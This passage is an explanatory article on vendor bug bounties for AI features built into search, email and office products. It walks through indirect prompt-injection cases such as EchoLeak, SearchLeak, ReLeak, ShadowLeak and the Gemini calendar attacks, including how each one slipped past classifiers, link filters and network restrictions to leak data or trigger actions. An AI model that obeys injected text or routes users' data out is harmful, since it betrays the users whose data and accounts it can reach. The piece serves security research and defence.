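# Why software vendors extend bug bounties to AI features built into mainstream products

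## What a bug bounty is and how AI features came into it

A bug bounty is an organisation's standing offer to pay outsiders who privately report security flaws in its products, provided the reports meet published rules. Large software companies run many at once. Microsoft's *Bounty Programs* lists fifteen, with top awards ranging from $15,000 for flaws in some of its open-source code to $250,000 for flaws in Hyper-V, its software for running virtual machines. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have offered such payments for flaws in generative AI products, including the AI features now built into web search, browsers and office software.

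### One report, from discovery to publication

Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, is a convenient example because Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* publicly describes most of the steps a bug report goes through. A researcher might suspect that Copilot in the Edge browser shows one user's private data to another under certain conditions.

The researcher first checks the scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw for which the vendor accepts or rewards reports. Microsoft's includes Copilot in Edge. She then opens her own test accounts and labels them as research accounts, so that her probing touches nobody else's data. If she does come across someone else's data, Microsoft requires her to stop at once, report what happened and delete what she saw. The company offers a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test within its rules. Without one, a researcher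 takes a legal risk, because many countries make it an offence to probe a computer system without the owner's permission.

She submits her report through an online portal. The report must describe the route of the attack, and the flaw must be reproducible on the current version of the product. Microsoft also asks for the ID of the Copilot conversation in which the flaw appeared. This requirement is peculiar to AI products, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently at different times and it helps engineers to see the exact exchange. To deal with the same difficulty, OpenAI (2026) said when it announced a bounty for safety problems that an attack in which a stranger's text hijacks a user's AI agent must work at least half the time to count.

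Staff then triage the report, checking whether it is valid, whether someone else has already reported the flaw, and how serious the flaw is. AI products complicate this step too, because a chatbot can print what looks like the output of a program it never ran. Microsoft typically pays nothing for reports of this kind of hallucination. It also does not normally pay for flaws that are already public, or for categories of flaw it is already working to mitigate.

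Triage takes skilled people's time, and AI tools have made weak reports very quick to write. The database company Turso, which closed its bounty in May 2026, estimated that such a report takes the sender perhaps a minute and the company hours, according to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?*. That autumn, Google stopped taking reports of product flaws under its open-source bounty after a surge of automated submissions, most of them invalid, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*.

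If the report passes screening, staff give it a severity rating based on how much harm the flaw could do and how easily an attacker could exploit it. Microsoft uses four grades (critical, important, moderate and low) and publishes two scales for assigning them, one for online services in general and one for AI systems. The award depends on the grade and the type of flaw. For a flaw that discloses information, a complete report earns $12,000 at the critical grade, $6,000 at important, $2,000 at moderate and nothing at low. An incomplete report earns a tenth of those sums. OpenAI also pays a multiple of the basic award for a good report. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), OpenAI's reason is that a reliable proof of concept (a working demonstration of the flaw) isolates the bug for the engineers fixing it and shows them its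 impact.

Vendors can pay very different amounts for similar flaws. OpenAI published worked examples when it raised its rates in November 2026. Centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí*, a Czech news report, gives the figures as $51,577 for a hypothetical flaw that lets an attacker take over an account with one click and $171,925 for one that exposes other people's conversations. The second flaw is close to the case imagined here, and its reward is about fourteen times Microsoft's listed price. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because OpenAI's example is at the top of its scale with bonuses included, while Microsoft reserves the right to pay more than its table shows.

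Engineers then fix the flaw. If the flaw is in an online service, they change the vendor's servers, and users usually have nothing to install. Some vendors pay once they have confirmed a flaw, others only once they have fixed it.

The last step is publication. Microsoft's terms require researchers to follow coordinated disclosure, which means keeping details private while the vendor works on a fix. Researchers who find flaws outside any bounty often set a deadline instead, so that a slow vendor cannot keep a flaw secret indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, publishes 90 days after it reports a bug, fixed or not, and plans to shorten this to 30 days by January 2028. The AI developer Anthropic will give other vendors 30 days for serious flaws that its models find in their software, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic argues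 that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

### What a bounty is not

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a vendor's published rules for receiving flaw reports, with or without payment. Every bounty needs such a policy, but many organisations have one without offering a bounty. OpenAI had made commitments on coordinated disclosure before it offered payment, and OpenAI (2023) described its new bounty as building on them. Paid and unpaid reporting can also coexist in a single product. Microsoft accepts reports of harmful or offensive Copilot output through the same portal as security reports, under a separate heading, and typically doesn't pay for them.

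In a contracted security test, the vendor hires a firm, agrees on what it will examine and for how long, and pays whether or not the testers find anything. The testers often get inside access that a stranger would not. A bug bounty is open to people the vendor has never met, who can look wherever they like within the scope but earn nothing if they find nothing.

An internal red team is a group of employees whose job is to break their own company's systems before someone else does. People use the term more loosely for AI. In August 2023, Google and other companies took part in a public "red team" event at the DEF CON hacking conference, where thousands of outsiders tried to find problems in generative AI systems.

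Companies tend to combine these methods. In November 2026, OpenAI announced higher bounties and a partnership with an outside firm, Cathedral Systems, to test its infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*. OpenAI's own engineers also use its models to find and reproduce flaws and to test the fixes.

### Language models and where vendors put them

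A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a very large amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Copilot is a language model with a conversational interface.

The prompt is the text the model responds to. The user types some of it, and the developer usually adds standing instructions that the user never sees, on matters such as tone and forbidden subjects. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take into account at once. The developer's instructions, the user's question, the earlier conversation, and any documents the surrounding software has fetched must all fit inside it.

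An embedded AI feature is a generative model working inside an existing product, often with access to the user's data and the product's functions. A chatbot on its own web page reads mostly text from its developer or user, but an assistant in an email program may also read the inbox to summarise it, and may be able to draft replies. Many of those messages come from strangers, which allows indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads and the model follows them against the user's interest.

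Users of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, at first reached Copilot through a button that opened a separate page. Microsoft later placed AI summaries among the search results, with citations and a way to ask follow-up questions, as Cloud Wars described. By then, Bing's AI features were already built into other products. When Microsoft opened its AI bounty in October 2023, the program covered those features in the Edge browser and the Skype app as well as on Bing's site.

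Bounties have been narrower for AI in office software, where the model is closest to sensitive material. Microsoft's standing Copilot bounty covers the consumer versions, which researchers test from a personal account. People use Copilot in Outlook, Word, Excel, Teams and the rest of the office suite with a work or school account. Microsoft ran a dedicated bounty for those versions for one month in early 2026, open only to participants in a hacking event. An outsider who finds a flaw in them at another time has to use Microsoft's more general programmes.

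### How the programmes grew

The earliest bounties for AI products covered much the same flaws as those for any other website. Microsoft's first bounty to include its Bing Chat assistant paid between $500 and $15,000. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Opens Bing Chat Bug Bounty Program* lists examples of eligible flaws, all of them standard for web applications, such as bypassing a login or injecting commands into a database. OpenAI, which launched its own bounty the same month, excluded problems with its models' behaviour.

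By October 2023, Microsoft and Google had begun to write rules for AI itself. Microsoft had run an invitation-only research challenge and revised its severity scale for AI systems before it opened a dedicated programme. Google described the new problems in more detail. In *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, Richardson and Hansen (2023) named unfair bias, model manipulation and hallucination as concerns that traditional digital security had not had to deal with, and published guidelines on which of the new problems Google would reward people for reporting.

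Later changes mostly widened or tidied these offers. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* (2025) introduced payments of up to $5,000 for moderate flaws, which had previously earned nothing. At about the same time, Microsoft added Copilot on WhatsApp and Telegram to the scope. Google had been handling many AI reports under its programme for product abuse. *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a separate AI programme for them with a single set of rules, and reported that Google had already paid more than $430,000 for AI-related issues. The Chrome bounty now also has reward categories for AI features, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

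Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025) then widened the scope of the company's bounties. Previously, each product had its own list of what counted. Now a critical flaw with a demonstrable effect on any Microsoft online service could earn an award, even if the faulty code belonged to another company, and new services would come into scope on the day of their release. This matters for embedded AI because vendors add features faster than anyone updates the lists.

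OpenAI's changes in 2026 instead focused on problems that are not conventional security flaws. Its safety bounty accepts reports of some of these problems from the public. OpenAI (2026) also turned a separate one-off programme into a continuing private one, which offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak. This is a prompting method that defeats the model's safeguards across a whole set of test questions. The questions in this programme are about dangerous biology.

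| Date | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Microsoft accepts Bing Chat reports for bounties | WinBuzzer |
| 11 April 2023 | OpenAI opens its security bounty | OpenAI |
| 12 October 2023 | Microsoft opens an AI bounty, beginning with Bing | Microsoft |
| 26 October 2023 | Google extends its bounty to generative AI | Richardson and Hansen |
| February 2025 | Microsoft expands the Copilot bounty | Microsoft |
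| 6 October 2025 | Google opens a dedicated AI programme | Kotsovinos and Flynn |
| December 2025 | Microsoft puts all online services in scope by default | Microsoft |
| 17 February to 18 March 2026 | Microsoft runs an event-only bounty for Copilot in office software | Microsoft |
| 25 March 2026 | OpenAI opens a public safety bounty | OpenAI |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI makes its biology bounty a continuing private programme | OpenAI |
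| 1 October 2026 | Google pauses product-flaw reports in its open-source bounty; its AI programme is separate | TechRadar |

### What remains in dispute

Vendors' reasons for paying for AI flaws are less obvious than their announcements suggest. Richardson and Hansen gave the practical reason that outside researchers discover some of the biggest vulnerabilities. In the same paragraph, they linked Google's long support for such research to a commitment on AI vulnerabilities that Google and other companies had made at the White House a few months earlier. The announcement would read much the same whether a company wanted the bug reports, credit for keeping a promise, or both.

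Vendors also disagree on which flaws deserve money. In 2023 OpenAI said that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023). By then or soon afterwards, Anthropic was paying invited researchers to find such issues, and in *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024) it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI has since introduced a public bounty for some safety issues, but it still excludes jailbreaks. Google asks users to report harmful output through the product's feedback button.

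In July 2026 the code-hosting company GitHub cut its public bounties by at least half at every severity level and kept its best rates for an invited group to reduce the flow of poor reports, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Less than four months later, OpenAI raised the midpoints of its reward ranges more than fourfold on average for all but the least serious flaws. Microsoft paid a record sum of more than $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest year, ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* reported. That total covers all of Microsoft's products, and on its own it doesn't show whether their AI features became safer, or whether Microsoft would have found more flaws by spending the same money on its own testers.

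## What changes when a model sits inside search, email or office software

Suppose a stranger emails an office worker a message that includes an instruction to look up the latest sales figures and send them to a certain web address. An ordinary mail program treats the instruction as data. It stores, indexes and displays the message, and nothing more happens unless the worker follows the instruction. To make the program itself do more, an attacker has to find a fault in its code, such as in how it opens attachments.

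Her employer then adds an AI assistant, and she asks it to summarize the week's work on a project. The software around the model searches her mail and files for relevant passages and copies them into the context window with her question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If the stranger's message mentions the project, the search may pick it up. The model then receives the developer's instructions, the worker's question and the stranger's sentence as one stretch of text. It cannot reliably tell whose words to act on, so it may follow the stranger's and look up the sales figures.

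### How a stranger's text takes effect

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. Once a model reads web pages and emails, anyone who can write a web page or send an email can try to steer it. Researchers had generally assumed until then that the person attacking a chatbot was the person typing into it. Greshake and colleagues compared letting a model process retrieved text to letting a computer run a stranger's code.

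"Not What You've Signed Up For", a 2023 paper on indirect prompt injection, describes tests on a mock assistant and on Bing Chat. The mock assistant ran on OpenAI's models and had tools for searching the web, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and saving notes. The researchers fed it prepared content, and in one test an email caused it to forward the same malicious text to everyone in the user's address book. They tested Bing Chat in the Edge browser's sidebar, where it could read whatever page the user had open. Text that was invisible to the user could make Bing Chat ask for the user's name, recommend a fraudulent link or misreport search results. Bing Chat would end a conversation when a user typed in a known jailbreak, but the same kind of text worked when it came from a page.

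These experiments showed that the attack was possible but gave little evidence of how reliable it was. Greshake and colleagues kept their test pages on their own computers to avoid harming other users, so they did not show that Bing would find a planted page through an ordinary search. They reported no success rates, and they had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. They reported their findings to OpenAI and Microsoft, but called it a "grey area" whether they had discovered a new vulnerability, since people already knew that prompts could steer a model.

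Web programmers have long faced a similar problem with databases, where an attacker types commands into a form that expects a name or an address. They can largely prevent it because a database query has a fixed structure and the program can mark which part is data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) notes that natural language has no such structure to check. Developers can label outside text as untrusted and tell the model not to obey it, which helps, but Greshake and colleagues found it hard to imagine a foolproof defence.

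A successful attack takes several steps. The attacker first places text where the assistant might read it. The assistant retrieves that text while working for the user, and the model follows the attacker's instructions in its output. That output is only text, so the surrounding software has to act on it. The software may display a link or image, or carry out a tool call, which is a structured request from the model to do something such as delete a calendar entry. It does this with the user's permissions. A vendor can try to stop the attack at any of these steps.

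The software developer Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker and a way to send data out. This is a good test for the risk of data theft, but it doesn't cover attacks in which the assistant changes something, since an attacker who wants to delete a meeting doesn't need to get any data back.

### What the assistant adds to the attack surface

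A product's attack surface is every point where an attacker can put something in or get something out. Adding a model turns material the product already handled into new entry points. Researchers have put instructions for the model in emails, calendar invitation titles, shared file names and the text of web pages. Some assistants also accept links that contain a question, which is submitted when the user clicks. In January 2026 the security firm Varonis described an attack that used such a link against the consumer version of Copilot. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), one click was enough to start an exchange between Copilot and the attacker's server, which could then send further instructions based on Copilot's earlier answers. Inspecting the original link would not have revealed what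 the attacker was going to ask for.

The attacker also exploits the user's permissions. An outsider cannot log in to a company's Copilot, but Copilot can read the emails and files that the employee can read. When it looks up a confidential document for her, the company's access controls allow it because she is entitled to open the file. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers who found the EchoLeak flaw in Copilot as arguing that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data. Conventional permissions don't enforce such a rule, because they govern which people may open which files, not which text may influence a search.

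An attacker can use an assistant to send out stolen data in several ways, even if the assistant cannot send email. For example, the assistant can write the data into a web address, and whoever runs the website receives it when someone opens the link. *Trust No AI* (2024), a paper by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link, in characters the user could not see. The attacker received the data only if the user clicked the link. A researcher discovered the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Images can carry data out in the same way and are more dangerous than links, because most software loads them without a click.

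Sometimes stolen data is sent from the AI service rather than the user's computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email with invisible instructions made the feature collect private data from the inbox and send it to the attacker's website. Because the AI service made the request, the user's browser and her employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after receiving the report.

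ShadowLeak also depended on a connection between two companies' products. Such connections make the same flaw in an assistant more serious. In August 2026, Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, a set of weaknesses in consumer Copilot. Without connected accounts, the attack could reach only what the victim had told Copilot. If the victim had connected Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar, it could also reach passwords in emails, stored files and appointments, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*.

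Persistent memory lets an attack outlast the conversation in which it began. Greshake and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a mock assistant that saved part of an attacker's text as a note. After they reset the assistant, it behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation. It then read the note and came under the attacker's control again. CoSnitch, a flaw that Varonis reported in December 2025, allowed a similar attack on a real product, Microsoft's Copilot. An attacker could write a web page that added instructions to Copilot's memory of a user when the user asked for a summary of the page. These instructions survived password changes and sign-outs, the usual remedies for a compromised account. The United Nations University advised in its notice about the flaw that the only reliable remedy was for users to review and reset Copilot's memory settings themselves.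 Microsoft released its patch on 18 August 2026.

Finally, the same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Greshake and colleagues set their mock assistant to give the most predictable answers possible, but they could not do this with Bing Chat and warned that others might not reproduce their results exactly. An attack that told Bing Chat to stop using its search function worked often but not always. Their attack on GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, became much less effective inside larger programs. This inconsistency makes it easier to understand why OpenAI's safety bounty requires an attack to succeed at least half the time, although an attack that works one time in ten could still do a lot of damage if someone sent it to thousands of people.

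### How the testing load multiplies

The number of paths to test is the number of content sources multiplied by the number of capabilities. An assistant might read five kinds of content that outsiders can write: emails, invitations, shared files, web pages and links with a question written into them. It might also have four capabilities: searching the user's private files, displaying links and images, changing the calendar and saving things to memory. Testing whether each kind of content can trigger each capability means trying 5 × 4 = 20 paths. Adding chat messages as a sixth source raises the total to 24, and then adding a fifth capability raises it to 30.

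Many attacks use two capabilities in succession, such as one to find data and another to send it out. Counting each ordered pair of different capabilities adds 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 paths for the original assistant.

Each path also needs repeated tests because the model may respond differently to the same attack. Suppose an attack on one path succeeds in 10% of attempts, and that attempts are independent. A tester who tries it ten times has about a 35% chance of seeing only failures (0.9 to the tenth power) and wrongly concluding that the path is safe. She needs 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. The 20 simple paths alone would then require 580 attempts, using only one wording of the attack on each. An attacker can try other wordings, and a new version of the model may behave differently on all of them.

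A real testing team could skip some paths in such a grid because they are impossible in a given product or would do little harm, and it could use software to run many of the attempts. But with so many combinations, a vendor can test each part of an assistant carefully and still miss one of them.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is the best-known example of such a combination. Aim Security, which sells protection for AI systems, found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025 and published it that June. It is listed in the public catalogue of known software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025) called the underlying technique an "LLM scope violation" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* and said that Aim had disclosed several attack chains to Microsoft. Most of the detail below comes from Reddy and Gujral, who worked from Aim's published account.

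The attacker only needed to be able to send the victim an email. Aim called the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attack took effect only if, during her ordinary work, she asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the message, so the attacker could not be certain when or whether it would work.

Microsoft had expected attacks of this kind and built several defences. A classifier screened incoming text for attempts to instruct Copilot, but the wording of Aim's email got past it. When the victim later asked about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the email, followed its instructions and wrote sensitive details into the web address of an image. A second defence removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed the format of this link. The victim's software then tried to load the image automatically. A third defence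 stopped the software from contacting unapproved websites, so the researchers sent the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service, which passed it to their server. The email had also told Copilot not to mention it, so the victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Some of these weaknesses would be familiar to any web security tester. The Teams service that forwarded requests, for instance, was a problem that didn't involve AI. The model connected an outsider's email to the company's confidential documents, which no one had intended.

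Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale, in the critical range. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* records that the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored the same flaw at 7.5, in the high range. Both assessments describe an attack over a network that requires no login and no action by the user. Severity scores involve judgement, so they can differ even when assessors agree on the basic facts.

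Microsoft took nearly five months to fix EchoLeak, which Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss described as on the "very high side" for such a problem. According to Kundu's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, the company had a fix ready by April but held it back after its engineers found further vulnerabilities in May. It had first tried to block the attack's routes through each affected app, but this failed because the AI behaved unpredictably and there were too many routes. Microsoft finally fixed the flaw on its own servers. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that no one had exploited it in the wild.

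Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production AI system. That claim seems too strong, because Rehberger's paper describes the flaw from 2024 in the same product, and Willison wrote on the day of the disclosure that he had already seen this attack pattern in a dozen products. Aim's claim that EchoLeak was the first to need no click is narrower and easier to defend.

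### The Gemini calendar study

EchoLeak was about stealing data. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) examined what else an attacker could do with an assistant that has access to a person's phone and home. They studied three products that run on Google's Gemini models: the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant. They ran all the tests on their own accounts.

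The attacker needed to know the victim's Gmail address and send an invitation, an email or a shared file. In most of the demonstrations, the instructions were in the title of a calendar invitation, which Gemini read only when the victim asked about her upcoming events. The researchers call this a "half-click" attack because the victim has to do something, though it is something many people do every day. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis, adds that even then the attack might not be triggered, because Gemini had to retrieve the planted event. A victim's settings could also keep an unknown sender's invitation out of her calendar. Those settings would help less against a former partner or a colleague, and the researchers considered such attackers as well as strangers.

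Google had designed Gemini to limit the damage from this kind of attack. A central model plans each task and hands parts of it to specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for home devices. The agents cannot start one another, and each has a separate working context. But the calendar agent has to report the user's events to the central model, and the attacker had put instructions in an event's name. Under those instructions, Gemini was to wait for the user's next ordinary remark, such as a thank-you, before acting. By then the central model was responding to the user again and could start any agent.

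In this way, the researchers deleted calendar entries, turned on a boiler and opened motorised windows in an apartment. On Android phones, they could also launch other apps. They used the web browser to find the victim's approximate location and to send the titles of six meetings to an outside server, and they started a Zoom call that streamed video of the victim. The paper counts 14 scenarios, but for planting disinformation in Gemini's memory it relies on someone else's earlier demonstration, and it presents a worm that would spread through users' contacts as something an attacker could build from the other parts.

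Nassi and colleagues then rated each scenario, using a method they adapted from car security. They scored how easy an attack was from 0 to 3 on six factors and averaged the scores. Most attacks needed only a laptop (3), a computing graduate's skills (2), no particular timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day of preparation (3) and a routine action by the victim (2). The average is 2.5, just above the paper's threshold of 2.4 for "very likely". They combined that rating with the worst financial, operational, safety or privacy harm the attack could cause.

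The paper's main finding is that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk, although its own list has ten of the 14 scenarios in that range, which is 71%. More importantly, the six factors behind the "likely" ratings measure how easily someone could carry out an attack, not how many people are trying. An attack rated "very likely" might never have happened to anyone.

The authors also estimated the risk with several proposed defences in place, such as asking the user for confirmation before an action and preventing one tool from triggering another. They scored the ease of attack at 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, which averages about 1.2 and counts as "unlikely". These scores are their judgement of how much expertise, equipment and time an attacker would then need, not measurements.

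The researchers reported the findings through Google's bug bounty on 22 February 2025 and met the company in March. Google asked for 90 days to work on defences, and the paper appeared in August. In a statement the researchers published, Google said it had reprioritised work already under way. It said it had required confirmation for more sensitive actions, improved its detection of suspicious links and deployed a classifier for malicious instructions, then rerun the original attacks and many variations to test the changes. The statement also called the scenarios "theoretical", which is an odd description of attacks the researchers had filmed, but probably fair if Google meant that no real user had suffered them. Neither Google nor the researchers described any such victim.

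### Search and mail flaws reported in 2026

A search box with a built-in assistant can carry out an attacker's instructions. Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise has a feature that searches an employee's mail, meetings and files. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), Varonis's account of a flaw in this feature, reports that an attacker could use it to steal security codes, email messages, meeting details and private files. The victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained a search request that told Copilot to find certain emails and put their contents into the web address of an image.

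Microsoft had again built defences, but according to a press report reposted by SoylentNews, one failed because it acted too late. Copilot's answers appear on the screen bit by bit, and the safeguard made images in an answer harmless only after Copilot had finished writing. By then the browser had already requested the image through Bing, which Copilot's rules treated as a trusted site, and Bing then contacted the attacker's server.

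SearchLeak does not fit neatly into either of the usual types of prompt injection, because the attacker's words arrived where the user's own words normally go. A defence that labelled emails and web pages as untrusted would not have labelled them. Severity ratings also differed more than usual. The press report said that Microsoft had given the flaw its highest rating, while the security site Penligent lists a CVSS score of only 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in June 2026.

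The best-documented mail case of the year is ReLeak, a set of three zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Cato AI Labs published on 3 December 2026. The same team had found EchoLeak as Aim Security, which was renamed after Cato Networks bought it in September 2025. As with EchoLeak, each attack began with an email that Copilot read while handling an ordinary request, and Microsoft's classifier for such attacks did not stop them. The three differ in how the data got out, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives a separate catalogue number and patch date for each.

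| Flaw | How the data left | Patched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-78501 | Copilot ran a program that contacted an outside server, despite restrictions on network access | 17 September |
| CVE-2026-124132 | Copilot created a document containing a link, which Microsoft's background systems then opened | 11 November |
| CVE-2026-124115 | Copilot put the data in an image address, which Bing then fetched | 15 November |

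Two of these exits depended on Copilot's ability to create documents and run code, not just answer questions. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that the document attack could send data out even after the conversation had ended. It also says that Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so Microsoft took between four weeks and three and a half months to fix each one, less time than it took for EchoLeak. When Cato published, only the code-running flaw had a public severity score, which Microsoft had set at 8.6.

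Cato complained that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products, but the record gives its complaint some support, because the same kind of email could still make the same assistant act against its user about 18 months later. The record is also consistent with Microsoft having closed the particular attack routes in EchoLeak while Copilot's newer functions opened others. The researchers had used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts, which is one way to work through the large number of combinations, and attackers can do the same.

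### How often such attacks happen

None of these accounts identifies a victim. Microsoft said it knew of no exploitation of EchoLeak, Cato was not aware of any customers affected by ReLeak, and Penligent quotes a US government entry that lists exploitation of SearchLeak as "none". Microsoft's statement is the most informative, because the company can examine servers that outside researchers cannot, but it is not conclusive. In several attacks the data left through Microsoft's own services, where it might be hard to distinguish from normal traffic, and EchoLeak's email was designed to leave the victim with nothing to report.

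Readers also cannot tell from the accounts how common the flaws are. Researchers publish the attacks that worked, usually without saying how many products they tested or how many attempts failed. Security companies have a commercial reason to look for flaws in widely used products, so the number of cases involving Copilot may reflect its popularity as much as its security. To estimate a rate, someone would have to run the same attacks against a broad range of assistants, repeat each one enough times to allow for chance, and publish the failures along with the successes.

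## The case for paying outsiders to test embedded AI

Outside researchers found EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the Gemini calendar attacks in products that Microsoft and Google had already tried to protect against such attacks. Both companies employ people to break their own products, but those people had either missed the routes the outsiders used or not yet closed them. This is the simplest argument for a bounty, and Richardson and Hansen relied on it when they extended Google's bounty program to generative AI in October 2023. They cited the decades of experience in Google's safety teams but still wanted outsiders to help find new kinds of flaws.

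The case for paying outsiders is probably stronger for an embedded assistant than for most software. EchoLeak combined an email, an image address and an approved Teams service. In a large company, different teams are likely to look after each of these, but an outsider can ignore those divisions. There are also far more outsiders than employees, which helps because the number of paths to test grows quickly in these products.

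Google later published some evidence that outsiders were finding real problems. In the first year after the extension, researchers sent more than 140 reports about its generative AI products, and about one in six (roughly 23) led a product team to make changes, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. That rate was similar to the rate across all of Google's bounties. Google did not say how many of these problems its own testers would have found anyway.

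A researcher who reports a good finding may not have needed payment to look for it. For security firms such as Aim, Varonis and Cato, a well-publicised flaw in Copilot is good advertising whether or not Microsoft pays for it. Nassi and colleagues got a research paper out of their finding. A bounty should matter more to a student or freelance tester who has nothing to sell and could spend the same weeks testing a website that pays bounties.

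The vendors' second argument is that generative AI brings unfamiliar kinds of flaw. A conventional bug is usually a departure from what the programmers intended, and engineers can point to the faulty code. Much of a language model's input and configuration is in ordinary language, which Google found made it harder to define a valid bug. Staff sometimes could not reproduce a problem even from a clear report with a video, because closely related models respond differently and a flaw can vanish and return as Google adjusts a model. When an attack failed, staff could not tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the attack worked only about once in a hundred attempts.

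Researchers need to know in advance which flaws qualify for a bounty. Suppose a researcher thinks two weeks' work would give her a one-in-five chance of finding a flaw worth $15,000. Her expected return is $3,000. If she also thinks the vendor has only an even chance of accepting the flaw as eligible, her expected return falls to $1,500, and she may choose to test something else. Richardson and Hansen published guidelines with their announcement so that anyone could see what was in scope, and they expected this to bring in more reports.

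Clear rules cannot settle disagreements about what the rules should be. During that first year, many researchers worked on jailbreaks, which Google had clearly excluded. Google summed up the researchers' feedback as "do more".

### Google's criteria of 2023

Google (2023) published its bug bounty guidelines for AI as a table of 16 scenarios, nine eligible for a reward and seven not. It based the guidelines on the attacks its red team considered most realistic.

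The table begins with prompt attacks. Google would pay for an injection that is invisible to the victim and changes their account or other assets. The calendar invitation that made Gemini delete a user's appointments fits this description. Google would also pay for an injection into a tool whose answers feed into decisions that directly affect other people. For example, a job applicant might hide text in her CV that makes a screening model reject her rivals. Extracting the developer's standing instructions qualified only if they contained sensitive information. Google excluded jailbreaks, false statements and other bad output in the researcher's own session, and sent reports of these to a separate channel.

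A model sometimes memorises parts of its training text, and a user who keeps asking may get it to repeat them word for word. Google would pay for recovered text if it was sensitive and not public, but not for a passage from a public web page.

An attacker can also tamper with the model by installing a backdoor or planting misleading examples in the training data. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular input makes it do what the attacker wants. Google accepted reports of both attacks, but only where the product used the model's output to change a victim's account or data.

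Adversarial perturbation means altering an input, often slightly, so that a model produces the wrong output. Google would reward a researcher who could reliably use this method to fool a security control, such as a filter for malicious files. Errors with no plausible route to harm did not qualify, such as a photo program mistaking a doctored picture of a cat for a dog.

Google offered to pay researchers for model theft if they extracted the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model. Google did not pay for approximate reconstructions or for details of models that were not confidential.

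Google would also consider any other flaw that clearly met its general standards for a security or abuse issue. It would not pay for issues it already knew about, output that seemed to infringe copyright, or harmful uses of AI that were already possible with other tools. For example, a chatbot's answer to a dangerous question was ineligible if the answer was already online.

Most of these rows depend on whether an attack affects a victim's account, data or treatment. This is why Google might pay for a report of a sentence hidden in an invitation but not for a report of the same sentence typed by the user. The test doesn't explain every row. In model theft the victim is Google itself, and the people whose details appear in training data may never have used a Google product.

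The criteria's two main rows on prompt injection also did not clearly cover an email that makes an assistant send the contents of a confidential document to a stranger, because this changes nothing in the victim's account and involves no decision about her. EchoLeak later made this kind of attack famous. Google would very likely have accepted a report of it under the general row, but researchers would have had to work that out themselves.

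### Google's programme of 2025

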